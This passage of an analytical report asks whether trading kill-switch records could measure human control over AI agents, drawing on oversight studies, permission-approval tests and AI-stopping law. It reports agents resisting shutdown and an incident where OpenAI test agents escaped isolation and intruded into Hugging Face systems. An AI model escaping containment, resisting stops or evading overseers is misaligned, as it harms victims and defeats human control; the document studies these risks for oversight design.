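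For these reasons, a regulator could sensibly begin with a confidential trial. It could collect counts from a few dozen firms for two or three years, promise not to penalise any firm for the number itself, and compare the counts with the venues' order records. If recorded activations fell while the order records showed just as many sudden withdrawals, firms would probably be avoiding the count, and the regulator would know this before publishing anything.

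## Whether trading figures could be a yardstick for AI agents

Such a trial would show how often trading firms stop their algorithms. But some people have a worry about AI agents that is broader than faulty orders, and the trading figures would be a useful yardstick only if they were relevant to that worry too.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy even if no AI system ever seizes power. It holds that the economy mostly serves people because it depends on them. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

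People would also make fewer of the decisions. A company that insisted on close human oversight of its investments and suppliers would lose business to rivals that left these choices to faster AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay wealthy but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. This is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

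To detect the change early, Kulveit and colleagues want measures of human control over economic decisions, including "the scale of unsupervised AI spending". Their list doesn't include overrides, but "unsupervised" is hard to define without them. Suppose a company's agent spends $10 million a month and a manager can stop any payment. The spending is supervised if the manager regularly catches bad payments before they go through, but most of it is unsupervised in practice if the manager has never stopped one or usually finds out a week later.

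### What trading has that most agents lack

The main argument for using trading figures as a yardstick for AI agents is that trading records link each order to a person or algorithm and show precisely when it occurred. European law also defines the kill switch and makes a designated person responsible for restarting strategies that a throttle has disabled.

Records of AI agents are often much poorer than trading records. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's software belong to the same agent session. Without that link, Anthropic could not work out when a customer's agent went wrong and when it stopped.

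Oversight in trading also takes place under fairly good conditions, because traders are trained, watch dedicated screens and may lose money if they are slow. Even so, a Citigroup trader took about ten minutes to notice a mistaken sale of shares in 2022. An office manager who checks on an AI purchasing agent between meetings will probably take longer, so trading figures might be an optimistic estimate of how fast people notice faults elsewhere.

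### Where the comparison breaks down

A trading kill switch can cancel open orders, which usually costs nothing because nobody has accepted them yet, but it can't undo completed trades. Most of what a spending agent does resembles a completed trade, since paying an invoice or signing a contract already affects another party. If a purchasing agent orders 500 laptops instead of 50 and pays a deposit, shutting it down prevents further mistakes, but getting the deposit back depends on the supplier.

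*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises two further problems: someone has to anticipate the events that should trigger a kill switch, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The first applies mainly to automatic stops, because a person can use a switch for a reason nobody foresaw, as staff at Tyler Capital did when a ship cut their cables. The second is harder to solve, because an agent may have already sent an email or paid a stranger, which may be hard to reverse.

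Agents can also be harder to stop completely. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Perez, a law professor, observes that control over an agent may be divided among the model's developer, a cloud provider, the business using it and other services, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A capable agent might also resist being stopped, unlike a conventional trading algorithm. Such resistance is rare in the public record so far. Perez found two cases among 1,213 AI incidents, one involving a robotaxi and the other a chatbot.

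Many trading stops are automatic, so a benchmark that includes them would overstate human control. Excluding them would omit the fastest controls.

The most serious objection is that stopping an algorithm quickly doesn't show that people chose its goals. A firm might stop every faulty algorithm within four seconds and still let its models decide what to buy all year. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the economy could drift away from human interests while each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Nobody would have a reason to override such a system, so the override records could look excellent during that drift. Slow or missing overrides can therefore reveal a lack of control, but a record of quick ones isn't evidence that people have control in this wider sense.

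### Borrowing the method or the number

Much of the method from trading could carry over to agents because it doesn't depend on what the system trades or buys. An operator could count each stop decision once, separate overrides from automatic stops, define in advance when latency starts and ends, and include faults that nobody caught at the time.

Trading figures would be a poor yardstick for AI agents, even if regulators had them. If a study found that trading firms typically stop a faulty algorithm within two minutes, the same response time would be more than fast enough for an agent that makes one purchase an hour but far too slow for one that sends hundreds of payments a second. Daily activation rates have a similar problem, because a trading firm's daily activity is not comparable to one shopping agent's.

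A ratio that takes account of speed might travel better. One candidate, proposed here, is the amount by which a system overshot its limit:

overshoot = value of unwanted transactions before the stop ÷ limit the operator had set

Knight's unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times the $2 million limit on the account that held them. Everbright's purchases came to about 90 times its daily limit. If a shopping agent with a $500 budget made $250 of unwanted purchases before its owner stopped it, the overshoot would be 0.5. The three systems work at very different speeds, but the ratio has the same meaning for each. The ratio is useful only if the limit is sensible, since an operator could make any failure look small by setting a huge limit.

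### How often people interrupt AI agents

The best public data on interruptions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. It covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and requests from other companies' agents that use Claude. In Claude Code, a "turn" is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

| Users of Claude Code | Share |
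|---|---|
| Turns interrupted, users with about 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns interrupted, more experienced users | About 9% |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically, users with under 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted a larger share of its turns. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per hour. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour of work than interrupting 5% of less experienced users' turns.

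Most of these interruptions do not resemble the use of a kill switch. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step personally. The 9% is therefore not comparable to a trading firm's activation rate, since it mostly reflects routine guidance rather than emergency stops.

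Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. These stops would need their own category in any count, because the agent chose them and they result from neither an override nor a preset limit.

The study has other limits. It covers one company's models, and its session data comes from one product. People mostly use that product for software, where mistakes are comparatively easy to test for. Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions. The published timings measure how long turns lasted, not how long an agent had been going wrong before the user stepped in.

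Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but that figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. One group of actions consisted of autonomous cryptocurrency trades, but Anthropic could not tell whether they were real.

### When people approve almost everything

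Many agents ask for permission before they act, but these requests may not guarantee human control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, though they reject 39% of whole plans.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point over the check alone.

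The testers also got worse with practice, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Citigroup had the same problem with its pop-up warnings. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its agent could run with fewer interruptions. But the gap is probably too large for either point to fully explain.

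In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. The agent goes back to asking for human approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Human refusals will therefore become rarer, even though fewer dangerous commands may get through, so the number of human interventions would be a misleading measure of safety. The decline would still matter to Kulveit and colleagues, because people lose their role partly through machines overseeing other machines better than people can.

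*AllPath* (2026) reports a few counts from a language-model agent that trades and proposes revisions to its own approach. By 2 October, the agent had made 119 proposals. People ruled on 60 and rejected three of those (5%). Another 56 took effect automatically, and three lapsed because newer ones replaced them. Waiting for a person delayed overnight revisions until the next morning, which was acceptable for changes to an investment thesis but would be too slow to stop a bad order.

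The same agent has a safeguard much like those in trading. If the account falls too far below its peak, every revision needs human approval again until a person resets the safeguard. It has never triggered, which could mean the agent traded well, the threshold was too loose, or the trial was short.

### The missing times

Public reports on AI incidents seldom include the times needed to calculate override latency. Perez used two AI models to classify incidents from a public database by what, if anything, had stopped the system. In about 80% of them, nothing had. In the other 241, a company, regulator, court or infrastructure provider was usually responsible for the stop, and only 32 involved a technical cutoff built into the system. The classification does not cover how long each stop took.

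Systems that act with little supervision were stopped more often, in 32% of 120 cases. But two thirds of those cases involved physical harm, so they are a poor guide to agents that spend money. The database also has the same bias as published trading failures.

A serious incident in July shows what a fuller record would need to include. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez's account does not give the length of time between the agents' escape and the end of the intrusion.

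Even if that time were known, it would be unclear whose latency it was. The victim stopped the agents' attack before OpenAI, their operator, had identified them as the source. OpenAI should get no credit for a fast override, just as a trading firm should get none when an exchange notices its runaway algorithm first.

Data on agents' payments is scarcer still. In the Bank of England speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, and that people still completed the purchases. How users should give consent for a series of purchases, and who pays for a mistaken one, remained unsettled. No payment company or agent platform appears to publish how often customers revoke an agent's permission to spend. Such a figure would need careful interpretation, because a customer might revoke permission after a mistake or simply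 because the agent had finished booking a holiday.

### The law on stopping AI systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let their overseers "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. It sets no time limit for the halt. Another article requires organisations using a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. As Perez points out, no public authority has the power to press the stop button.

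The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, so the August date is worth checking against the current text.

Article 14 does not currently cover AI-based trading. ESMA states that the Act does not treat it as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually. A trading firm's duty to be able to stop its AI therefore comes from RTS 6, which applies whether or not the algorithm uses AI. An agent that orders a company's office supplies would probably fall outside both Article 14 and RTS 6.

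Binding rules are also rare elsewhere. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. One of these, a Chinese regulation on human-like AI services in force since July, requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. This comes fairly close to requiring an activation record. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, but Congress has not passed it.

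Microsoft's internal standard for AI, published in 2022, comes closest to covering speed. It requires developers to describe how they would turn off a feature and how long the shutdown would take to reach everywhere the feature runs. That time is only the last stage of override latency.

### Proposals to copy trading controls

Several authors have suggested trading as a model for controlling AI agents. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to check every action an agent takes.

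Most of the other proposals concern automatic controls. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends circuit breakers for economies in which many agents trade with one another. These would first slow particular agents and could eventually pause all non-essential activity. Trading would resume once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained, but the proposal does not specify whether a person would classify it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, to give others time to respond. This would help people more than a faster kill switch would, because they could act before the harm occurs.

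*From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses trading firms as a case study of oversight at several speeds, from circuit breakers that act within milliseconds to quarterly reviews of the rules. This division seems sensible, since people are bad at the fastest decisions but can still set the limits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that trading agents have explicit risk budgets, independent monitoring and records that investigators can use later. It cites US and European rules together as requiring kill switches, although the SEC's Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches.

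*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) observes that algorithmic trading rules already require the controls that many academic designs for AI trading agents lack, and that nobody has yet worked out how each control should apply to agents. It also calls for a shared way of classifying agent failures.

Nobody appears to have proposed using the activation logs as a benchmark for AI agents, by comparing how often and how quickly people stop trading algorithms with the same figures for agents. Existing proposals would copy the controls, and some would keep better records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, comes closest among work on agents. It argues that tests of oversight should measure whether people detect a problem, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether they recover from it, not just whether an approval button exists.

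### A minimum record for agents

A fair comparison would need one entry for each stop, whoever or whatever caused it. The table shows the minimum an entry might contain, using an invented hotel whose AI purchasing agent misreads a pack size and orders far too many towels.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent, operator and task | Purchasing agent 3, ordering linen |
| Limit, and who last set it | $5,000 a day, set by the finance manager in March |
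| First wrong action | 09:12 |
| First alert | 09:40, when spending passed half the limit |
| First human response | 09:55, when the duty manager opened the alert |
| Command to stop | 09:58 |
| Last action stopped | 10:01, when the final pending payment was cancelled |
| What caused the stop | A person (the alternatives are a preset limit, another AI system or the agent itself) |
| Reason | Wrong quantity |
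| What was stopped | All purchases by this agent |
| Unwanted transactions | $3,000, of which the supplier refunded $2,400 |
| Restart | 14:00, by the finance manager, after correcting the pack size |

The override latency in this example is 49 minutes, 28 of them before the alert. The overshoot is 0.6, and the hotel lost $600. A payment provider could independently confirm several of the times, as a trading venue can, which would make it harder for an operator to change the record afterwards to look better.

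Operators would also have to report exposure, such as the number of transactions, their total value and the hours each agent ran. The number of agents each person supervises matters too, because a manager with 200 agents cannot watch them as closely as a manager with two. Faults found later, through an audit or a customer's complaint, need their own entries with the stop times left blank.

The records include who last set the limit because of the objection about goals. If they showed that AI systems were increasingly setting other agents' budgets and tasks, people would be losing influence even if they still stopped every faulty purchase within a minute. One workable way for an operator to measure unsupervised AI spending would be to add up the spending under goals and limits that no person had reviewed in the past year.

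However, a review can become a formality, so operators should also test their reviewers with deliberately bad proposals, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. A company whose managers reviewed every budget but approved nine out of ten absurd ones would have little real control over its spending.
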